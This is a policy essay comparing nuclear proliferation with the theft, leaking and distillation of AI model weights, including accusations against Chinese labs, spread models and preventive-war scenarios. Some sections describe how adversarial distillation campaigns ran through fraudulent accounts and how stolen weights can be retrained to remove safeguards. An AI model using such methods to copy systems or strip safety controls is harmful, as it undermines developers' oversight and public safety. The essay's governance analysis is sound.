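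No single theory of motive fits the French record well. Choi and Lee emphasise money, which the Atomic Energy Commission wanted for its own nuclear development. Sarkar also describes a Gaullist belief that more nuclear-armed states would weaken the superpowers and give countries like France more freedom to act, which is close to Kroenig's argument. Goldschmidt's remark suggests that the plants themselves were not very profitable, though they may have helped France to sell reactors.

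West Germany was less willing than France to give way. Its 1975 agreement with Brazil included sensitive technology, and it went ahead despite American objections. Sarkar argues that Washington had less to offer the West Germans, whose leaders agreed among themselves about exports. The German industry also involved many private firms, whereas the French state largely controlled its own. Commercial success alone cannot explain the difference, because both countries' shares of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose by 12.5 percentage points between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent and France's from 5.5 to 18 per cent.

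Rabinowitz and Sarkar (2018), in *'It isn't over until the fuel cell sings'*, attribute the failure of the French pledges to India's 1974 nuclear explosion and to divisions within the French government. If they are right, American pressure on France worked largely because some powerful people there already wanted to stop. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reviews the American efforts over South Korea, Pakistan, Brazil and Iran and concludes that optimism about such pressure is misplaced. That seems fair about Pakistan but too pessimistic about South Korea.

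### Why Khan was harder to stop

A reprocessing plant takes years to build, and SGN could not deliver one without the French government's approval. The Americans therefore had time to object and knew whom to persuade. They could also pressure South Korea, which depended on American troops.

The United States did not protect Khan's customers, so it could not threaten to withdraw its protection. Khan sold without a public contract that anyone could cancel, and he did not need any government's approval. Pakistan could have stopped his sales but did not, and the United States often had other priorities in Pakistan.

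The timing of a withdrawal also made a large difference. South Korea had received almost nothing when it cancelled. Israel and China had enough equipment and training to finish on their own when their suppliers withdrew. Pakistan lost the French plant before it was complete, but by then it had Khan's centrifuges.

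## Copying of American AI models and the release of the results

A copied AI model can spread much faster than anyone can build a reprocessing plant. Someone can steal the file that holds a model's weights, or a competitor can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The developer can also release the model as open-weight, which means publishing the weights for anyone to download.

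Distillation and open release are both common, but as of December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

### Stolen and leaked weights

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The details of Khan's first sale to Iran stayed secret for longer than frontier models have existed. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that China has strong incentives to steal unreleased models and that its hackers are becoming more capable. A thief would have no reason to announce a theft, and a company that discovered one might not want its investors to know. Intelligence agencies might also stay quiet to protect their informants, as they did for years while watching the Khan network.

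The known losses of weights were leaks, and no state seems to have been involved. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then many people had the file and nobody knew how many copies there were. Swiss officials had the same problem when they tried to collect every copy of the Tinners' files. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither the LLaMA model nor the Mistral one would count as advanced today.

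Stolen weights behave exactly like the original model once the thief has machines that can run them. Distillation gives the copier less, because the copier needs a fairly good model of its own to train, and that model learns only to imitate the answers it is trained on.

Distillation is also an ordinary part of the business. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. She added that academics often distil companies' models too, and that most people in the field regard this as legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The current dispute is about permission and scale. American law may do little to regulate either, since, according to a June article in Fortune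 (2026), export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation.

### The accusations

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

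On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign that it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. According to Euronext, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure for Alibaba.

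| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Letter to senators, June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Anthropic, September |
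| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Anthropic, September |

The two Alibaba figures cover periods that overlap by about five weeks, so they cannot simply be added together. They average roughly 640,000 exchanges a day in the earlier period and 1.6 million in the later one. Alibaba may have copied more over the summer, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising Alibaba's accounts.

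Moonshot also used Claude to serve its customers, so not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. This happened almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

The American government made its own accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA (its signals-intelligence agency), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had copied from, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They say the copying has gone on since at least late 2024 and also affected models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

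It is hard to know how independent the agencies' account is of the companies' own claims. The agencies repeat, for example, Anthropic's February claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and others of copying, in a February memo to a House committee, according to Mahmood, a witness before the same committee. Three American competitors, each with its own records, have now described much the same behaviour. It seems very likely that some large-scale copying took place, even if outsiders can't check the totals.

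The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. The same question of state direction arose about Pakistan's army and Khan's exports. The Chinese companies have an obvious commercial motive, which could explain their actions even if Beijing did not ask for them.

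### The replies

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

China's commerce ministry had already replied in July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. These two arguments are somewhat at odds. Beijing has also called American threats of sanctions "technological bullying", DW reports.

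Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" now that it had reached the top. He has a point about the industry's habits, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and news publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission. This argument is about whether the American companies are entitled to complain, and it isn't evidence that the copying didn't happen.

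### How much of the ability was copied

The three agencies say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, disagrees about Kimi. She told DW that much of its success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

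Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips. Chinese progress had made those controls look ineffective, and they look more effective if the progress came from copying. Anthropic may still be right, but its interests are a reason to look for other evidence.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. People who compared the answers were impressed at first, but further tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style and gained very little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The researchers concluded that building a better base model was a more useful way to catch up.

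By contrast, DeepSeek's own report on its R1 model, from January 2025, suggests that copying a strong model's reasoning helps a great deal, at least for a small model. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to problems. One of these models, based on a Qwen model, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, it solved 47 per cent.

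DeepSeek's 800,000 examples also give a rough sense of scale. Anthropic attributes about 190 times as many exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. It also says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in February look much less important, although DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies.

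The case against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. SecureWorld reports that the agencies linked DeepSeek's copying to two models, V3 and R1, and called V3's famous $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of copied data. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 the next month. Most of the American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later in 2025, so they could have contributed only to updated versions. DeepSeek had also said in its original report that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, so the figure was a poor measure of what V3 cost whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

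Something similar applies to Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained partly on answers from Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would restore customers' access to Fable after the American government lifted export controls on it, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it must have collected the answers before access was interrupted or added them very late in training. Material added in the two weeks before release is unlikely to explain most of what K3 can do.

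K3 did not inherit all the abilities of leading American models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and an OpenAI model. British and American government testers found its ability in cyber operations significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3 had not caught up in cyber operations by July, although Anthropic may be right in general when it warns that a distilled model can acquire dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on those subjects.

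The companies probably gained a good deal from copying in the later stages of training, especially in reasoning and coding, but they still had to build the large base models themselves. Measuring the gain properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

### From a copied model to a public one

All six companies that the agencies named have published open-weight models, though Alibaba has kept some of its strongest ones closed. If those models contain abilities copied from Claude or GPT, anyone with an internet connection can get them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, says there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious copying, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.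 Anthropic worries that the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks do not carry over to a distilled model, and that once its weights are public, no government can control who uses it.

American companies have already used Moonshot's Kimi models. In July Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gave Kimi some of its simpler work. Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model called Inkling. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of Claude's abilities may have passed through Kimi into Inkling, without Thinking Machines needing to use Claude. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it would be very hard to show, because Inkling's developers could not tell which of Kimi's abilities were copied.

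Khan's customers had to find him, pay him and wait for the goods to arrive by ship. Moonshot releases its model publicly, so it doesn't know who most of the recipients are and can't charge them for the file. It also can't limit the model to the enemies of its enemies, as Kroenig's strategic supplier would.

Companies probably give their models' weights away mainly because they can still charge for running the models, which most customers would rather not do themselves. Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of K3's output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $50 for Fable. Fortune reports that Moonshot's annual revenue had passed $200 million by the time it raised another $2 billion in May. A free model also attracts developers, some of whom later become paying customers. Foreign companies that would never send their data to China may be willing to use the model only if they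 can run it on their own machines.

Publishing also hurts competitors that depend on selling access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), writing that giving away Meta's models did not undercut its revenue because it did not sell access to them. Alibaba similarly earns money from cloud computing and benefits when more people have models to run. A newcomer with few customers has little revenue to lose, and it has even less to lose if it got part of the model's ability cheaply by copying. Publishing also brings some prestige, which was also a motive for the French atomic commission when it wanted to sell a reactor abroad.

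These are mostly the reasons of companies in a crowded market, and Gheorghe's account of competing nuclear suppliers fits them better than Kroenig's does. They would not apply to an intelligence agency that had stolen a model's weights. It would have no customers to attract, and publishing the weights would give up its advantage and reveal the theft. Anyone modeling onward spread should therefore be careful about using the Chinese companies' releases to predict what a thief would do.

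The expected punishment has also been low. In mid-June the American government prepared to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Uren. It made a similar choice in the 1980s over China's help to Pakistan. Uren doubts that Washington has enough leverage to stop distillation, because a profitable grey market sells access to American models to students, programmers and hobbyists in China, and the AI companies can buy the records of what those customers asked. The American government has also been reluctant to restrict open models in general. Axios reads the administration's comments in July as an attempt to protect open development while taking a hard line on China.

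### Chips and engineers

Anyone who copies a model still needs advanced chips to train their own model and run it for many customers. Anthropic says distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, so limits on chips should limit copying too. Chinese companies have partly got round the limits by using chips in other countries. *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic's Fable* (Park, 2026) reports that Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot had not responded when Park wrote.

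A new American rule tries to close this gap. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. But the rule is only a few weeks old, and its success will depend on data-centre owners knowing who their customers are. Some owners who do know may still not comply, like the Dutch company that kept selling Pakistan steel tubes after its government told it to stop.

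The companies the agencies named had capable researchers before any of the alleged copying, so a shortage of engineers constrains them less. In this respect they resemble China in 1960 much more than Libya in 2003. A government without such researchers could not do much with millions of copied answers, because it would have no good model to train on them.

But it wouldn't need to once another company had published the finished model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a small user can rent them or pay a hosting company by the token. DeepSeek charges 87 cents for a million tokens of output from its V4 model. The chip rule may slow the companies that make the next open-weight models, but it does very little to stop people from using the current ones they have already downloaded.

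## How to model the onward spread of a stolen AI model

A government that had secretly stolen an AI model would have different reasons for sharing or withholding it than the Chinese companies that publish their own models. Nuclear history helps identify the government's reasons, but it is a poor source of numerical estimates because a file spreads very differently from an enrichment plant.

### What carries over from the nuclear cases

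In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. An AI chip corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Both processes are slow and expensive, can lead to safe or harmful products, and could in principle be monitored by outsiders. They find this encouraging, because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades. Chips may even be easier to control, because a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

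But the comparison is about producing a model, which a thief doesn't have to do. Stolen weights are more like the weapons-grade uranium that China apparently gave Pakistan, except that the recipient can copy the weights.

A thief deciding whether to share a model would still consider who its enemies are, what it could get in return and who might punish it, much as France and China did with nuclear technology.

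A state that stole a model would also have trouble controlling its own people, as Pakistan had with Khan. Its intelligence agency would need engineers to run the model, and perhaps contractors or a friendly company. Any of them could copy the model and leave the original in place, whereas Khan's surplus centrifuges had to be physically taken out of a warehouse.

Recipients still need skill and equipment, though much less of both. Sella Nevo, who studies the security of AI models at the research institute RAND, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a thief would need some computing power, some understanding of machine learning and perhaps details of how the model is built. He considered these fairly minor compared with producing the weights. He cited estimates that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and that running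 a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens.

Some newer models are harder to run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips working together. A government with as few engineers as Libya had could hire people and rent the chips, but it would have to trust outsiders with the stolen model.

### What the comparison misses

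The most important of the limits that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge is that releasing model weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. Weapon designs are also easy to copy, but a state that has only a design usually cannot build a bomb. Weights already contain the result of training, the expensive stage, so someone with moderate expertise can use them without the computing power that training requires.

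The holder of a stolen model also gives up little by sharing it, because they keep the model and lose only the advantage of being its sole owner. By contrast, if Khan's account is right, China gave up 50 kilograms of uranium that it could have used itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that someone can compress a single copy of the weights and carry it off.

Nobody can reliably take back a stolen file. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor and Libya handed over its centrifuges, but the Swiss government lost track of copies of files in its own archive. The developer also loses control over how people use the model because, as Nevo explained, a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

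On the other hand, models age quickly, whereas the bomb design that Libya received was still dangerous when it was about 35 years old. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast a frontier model loses customers when its rivals keep improving. At that rate, the model's market share relative to all other products would halve about every three months. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

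How much this ageing matters depends on what the thief wants. Nevo thought it was relevant to competition between countries, although he added that a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. It matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model comes out.

Two smaller differences make AI harder to police. Inspectors can detect uranium at a border by its radiation, but chips give off no such signal. Enriched uranium also has only a few uses, so its owner's intentions are easier to guess than those of someone with a general-purpose AI model.

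### A simple model of private spread

The following model is illustrative, and its inputs are guesses rather than estimates. Suppose that someone holds a stolen AI model and may pass it to each of *n* others at a yearly rate *r*. A share *q* of those others can run it, and it stays useful for *T* years. By the end of that time, the chance that the holder has passed it to any particular one of them is 1 − e^(−rT). The expected number of new users per holder is therefore

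**n × q × (1 − e^(−rT))**

The table shows some results for *n* = 10. The slow case assumes a long useful life, like that of nuclear technology, and the fast case assumes a useful life like that of an AI model.

| Case | Yearly rate *r* | Useful life *T* | Share able to run it *q* | New users per holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 20 years | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 1 year | 0.3 | 1.18 |
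| Fast, ages sooner | 0.5 | 6 months | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Fast, ages later | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.3 | 1.90 |
| Fast, hard to run | 0.5 | 1 year | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Fast, easy to run | 0.5 | 1 year | 0.6 | 2.36 |

As in an epidemic, the spread depends on how many new users each user leads to on average. The chain eventually dies out if that average is below one, and the number of users tends to grow if it is above one, although a chain that starts with a single thief may still end by chance.

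The slow and fast cases fall on opposite sides of one, but they are too close together for that to mean much. The more important difference is that a holder has twenty years to pass the technology on in the slow case and only one year in the fast case. Governments could respond to the slow case by developing treaties and export controls, as they did over decades for nuclear technology, but in the fast case they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

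Only the product of *r* and *T* matters for the total, so a model that becomes obsolete twice as fast must also change hands twice as fast to spread as far. With these values of *n* and *q*, the result passes one when *rT* exceeds about 0.41. If open-weight models really catch up within about six months, a private copy is valuable to a thief's customers only briefly, which is a reason for some optimism about a single stolen model.

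Even the slow case assumes much faster spread than has occurred with nuclear technology. A holder with ten possible recipients and a rate of 0.02 for each has an 18 per cent chance of supplying at least one of them within a year, whereas historically recipients became suppliers at about 0.9 per cent a year. With the historical rate, the formula gives about 0.05 new users per holder, so nuclear technology has stayed far below the threshold. A stolen model would have to spread much more readily to cross it. It probably would spread more readily, since copying is so easy, but there are no data for estimating the rate.

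Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes every new holder has ten contacts of its own. If all the holders know the same ten governments, only three others can ever run the model, and the question is how soon they get it.

It also counts only users, but someone who cannot run a model can still pass it on. Libya, for example, could have copied the drawings of its Chinese weapon design even though it could not have built the weapon. If every holder shares at the same rate, each creates 3.3 new holders in the slow case and 3.9 in the fast case. Copies could therefore spread widely even where few people can use them, and an unused copy may later reach someone who can.

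### When somebody publishes the model

Open release needs to be modelled separately from private sharing because it makes the model available to everyone at once. If each holder publishes the model at a rate of 0.05 a year and a thousand parties could run it, one holder has about a 5 per cent chance of publishing within a year, which adds about 49 expected users. Private sharing in the fast case adds 1.18 expected users.

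That average is misleading, since in 95 cases out of 100 nobody publishes and the number is zero. But it shows that a small chance of publication can matter more than all private transfers combined. Private transfers also make publication more likely. If five holders each have the same rate of publication, the chance that at least one publishes within a year is 22 per cent. A thief that trusts its ally not to misuse a model should also ask whether the ally can keep the file secret.

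### When a thief would rather be the only holder

The supplier's inequality applies to a thief with one change of notation. Since *q* now means the share of parties that can run the model, write the chance of punishment as *d*. The thief shares the model if

*p*(*h* − *f*) + *P* > *ds*

As before, *p* is how much the transfer helps the recipient, *h* the harm to a shared enemy, *P* the payment and *s* the severity of the punishment. For a thief, the lost freedom of action *f* should also include the loss of the advantage of having a model the recipient lacks.

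A large power with many rivals would usually keep the model to itself. It can use the model directly against its enemies, so it gains little from arming somebody else, and it doesn't need the money. A poor and isolated government has more reason to sell, as North Korea seems to have done with its reactor.

Even a thief that wants money has reason to sell few copies. A buyer of model weights can resell them the same day, unlike Iran, which could not easily make more centrifuges to resell. The thief could therefore probably charge a high price only once or twice. Each further copy would also make discovery more likely, because more people would know about the theft and the original developer might recognise its own model.

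A thief may prefer to keep the model file and let allies send questions to the model. This resembles the reported plan for a "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which would supply enriched uranium without sharing the technology. Keeping the file is safer for the thief than sharing it, though an ally with good engineers could train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

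A thief's reasons for sharing a stolen model, and for keeping it, weaken as the model ages. Buyers will pay less for it, it will do less harm to the thief's enemies, and being its only holder will be less of an advantage. That advantage falls fastest if the thief acquires a newer model. Khan sold Iran the type of centrifuge that Pakistan was replacing, and a thief with continuing access to a developer's systems might similarly pass on last year's model. The risk of deliberate transfer may be greatest after the thief has a better model and before everyone else does.

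These considerations restrain governments more than they restrain an engineer who could sell a copy for private gain.

### Why the spread of weapons can cause war

The victim of a theft might use force to stop the model from spreading. This would be a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Such wars can happen even when both sides would prefer a peaceful settlement. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, traces them to the same commitment problem that nuclear suppliers face, since the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

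*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) presents a mathematical model of two states dividing something they both want. State A has a new weapon, and state B has some chance of getting it each year, through its own research or espionage. Until then, B can offer concessions. War breaks out if even the largest concession would not make up for what A expects to lose when B gets the weapon.

To illustrate their condition with invented figures, suppose A would win a war with 90 per cent probability while only it has the weapon, and with 50 per cent probability once both do. War would leave each side worse off by a tenth of the disputed benefits every year from then on, and A values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. A then prefers to attack if B's chance of getting the weapon is above about 11 per cent a year. If the chance is lower, B can make enough concessions to keep the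 peace.

Bas and Coe find that war is generally more likely when the shift in power is large, probable and lasting. One of their examples is New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, where Maori tribes that had just acquired muskets attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the attackers wanted to act before the other tribes could buy muskets from European ships.

Bas and Coe also consider what happens if B's chance of success grows over time. A then has good reason to wait, because war is destructive and B may be years from succeeding. But B might get lucky and have the weapon before A acts. They think this helps explain why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American officials expected the Soviets to need much longer than they did, and Soviet spies had probably saved more time than the officials realised.

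Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, focus on whether a state can see its rival's military investment. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power result from states' decisions to invest in their militaries. If the rival's investment is visible, the threat of attack deters it and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, the rival may be tempted to finish in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. Knowing this, the other state may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming.

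*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a nuclear programme as a hidden effort that progresses gradually. A rival state watches the programme and waits to attack until it seems close to success. Because the rival sees the programme imperfectly, it sometimes waits too long and sometimes attacks by mistake. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation.

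The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes and notes that many of the targets were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

### How long the victim has to act

Other governments can watch a state develop a nuclear weapon, but a stolen model file is already complete. The thief may need to assemble chips and engineers before it can do much with the model, and outsiders might notice that, though they probably would not notice a second copy of the file. The theft itself is therefore closer to the hidden effort that Debs and Monteiro describe than to a programme that moves slowly towards a bomb.

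The spread model gives a rough idea of how much time the victim has. With *n* possible recipients, each receiving the model at rate *r*, the chance that the thief is still the only holder after *t* years is e^(−nrt).

| Time since the theft | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 3 months | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 6 months | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 1 year | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Destroying the thief's copies can contain the model only if nobody else has one. Suppose the benefit of containment is twice the downside of an attack. Attacking is then worthwhile only while there is a better than even chance that nobody else has a copy. In the slow case, that period lasts about three and a half years after the theft, so the victim can gather evidence and try diplomacy first. In the fast case, it lasts about seven weeks.

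This is optimistic for the victim because it assumes that an attack would find every copy the thief had made. If the chance of that were only one in two, an attack would break even on average if launched at the moment of the theft, and lose on average if launched later. The odds look better if the victim cares only about recipients who can run the model. In the fast case, the chance that none of them has received it directly from the thief is still 0.69 after three months, though unused copies may be on their way to them by then.

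A government that believed it was in the fast case would therefore feel pressure to act within weeks, when it knew least about who had taken the model and whether they had shared it. The Americans and British could watch the Khan network for about three years before seizing a ship, but a stolen model would almost certainly have spread in that time. Acting sooner means relying on weaker evidence, and Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars to start that way.

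*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that the American government could be much less able to respond once someone has stolen or leaked a powerful model. It recommends putting the necessary security in place before companies develop such models, along with response plans and regular drills. The figures above support that advice, because a government that starts planning after a theft may use up most of the time it has to respond.

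A settlement would also be hard to reach. The thief could offer to delete the model in return for some concession, but it could not prove that it had no other copy, so the victim might make the concession and get only a promise that nobody could enforce.

None of this makes war over a stolen AI model likely. In Bas and Coe's model, war is only worthwhile if the shift in power would last, and an AI model that is obsolete in a year gives its thief little lasting advantage. With the invented figures used earlier, state A loses about 0.4 of a year's benefits for every year it lacks sole possession. If it goes to war, it loses 0.1 every year from then on, which adds up to 1 at the rate it discounts the future. Fighting over a one-year loss of 0.4 would therefore be foolish, but a permanent loss would add up to 4, and fighting might make sense.

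The answer therefore depends on what the thief can do with the model while it is useful. The advantage will fade if the model mainly writes software, but if it can speed up AI research enough to keep its owner ahead, a year with it might have permanent effects. Even then, the victim would probably do better to attack the computing power the thief needs than to look for copies of the file, since data centres are large and fixed.

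### Theft in recent models of AI races

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which governments would hold back from destabilising AI projects because rivals could sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. The threat of sabotage could work against a project that is still training its model, but it offers less protection against a thief who already has the finished weights and needs only enough chips to run them.

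*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets out a dilemma for any American attempt to build superintelligence first. Rivals may keep pace with the project through espionage. Better security would reduce that danger but increase the danger that rivals see they are about to lose and attack. The argument is strongest if rivals believe that coming second would be a disaster, and much weaker if they expect to catch up within months.

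Theft can also speed up a race without any attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a scenario, *AI 2027*, in which the leak of a model's weights to a foreign power sets off a rush to copy the model and run it on a larger scale.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that an attacker could erase much of a rival's lead without taking the weights. It also says that AI might eventually help developers prevent cyberattacks reliably. In its payoff table, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. Those equal payoffs seem about right if theft makes a lead short-lived.

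More mathematical models differ mainly in how the weaker side catches up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who starts six months behind. Ideas diffuse from the leader to the follower, closing about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so a leader that stops completely stays ahead for 12 months. During an agreed pause, both sides' computing power keeps growing. After two years, a follower who cheated would need only 5.7 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to notice and respond. Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

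Theft would change this result a good deal, because it would close the 12-month gap at once instead of by a tenth each month. But even at equal capability, the follower's own research in Gan's model runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace, so a leader that was still developing AI would soon pull ahead again. A pause removes this option, the leader's easiest way to recover from a theft, so an agreement to pause makes it more important to protect the weights.

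In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each side's chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and the amount of technological uncertainty. If both sides pause and the lead is twice the measure of uncertainty, the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning. A theft that erased the lead would reduce this to 50 per cent. A sudden shift of this sort could cause a preventive war in Bas and Coe's model, provided winning the race brings a lasting advantage.

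Commey's model is closest to the spread model because each actor in it obtains a substitute for the original AI model at a constant rate, which combines theft, leaks, distillation, independent development and releases by competitors. Unlike the spread model, it doesn't include onward transfer, so one actor obtaining a substitute doesn't make the next actor more likely to obtain one.

| Model | How others catch up | What a theft would do |
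|---|---|---|
| Spread model | Each holder passes on copies at a constant rate | Create a new source for everyone else |
| Commey | Each actor finds a substitute by any of several routes | Give one actor the capability |
| Gan | Ideas diffuse from leader to follower | Close the gap at once |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | The outcome depends on the leader's advantage | Reduce that advantage |

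Combining Commey's approach with the spread model shows that a thief's decision to share a stolen model makes the most difference when nobody else could soon match it. Commey's illustrative rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute is 0.95 a year, which gives each of them a 61 per cent chance of having one within a year. A thief who shares at a rate of 0.5 a year raises that chance to 77 per cent. If the other routes were mostly closed and the first rate was only 0.1, the same thief would raise the chance from 10 to 45 per cent. Models that nobody else could soon match are also the ones a thief has most reason to keep to itself.
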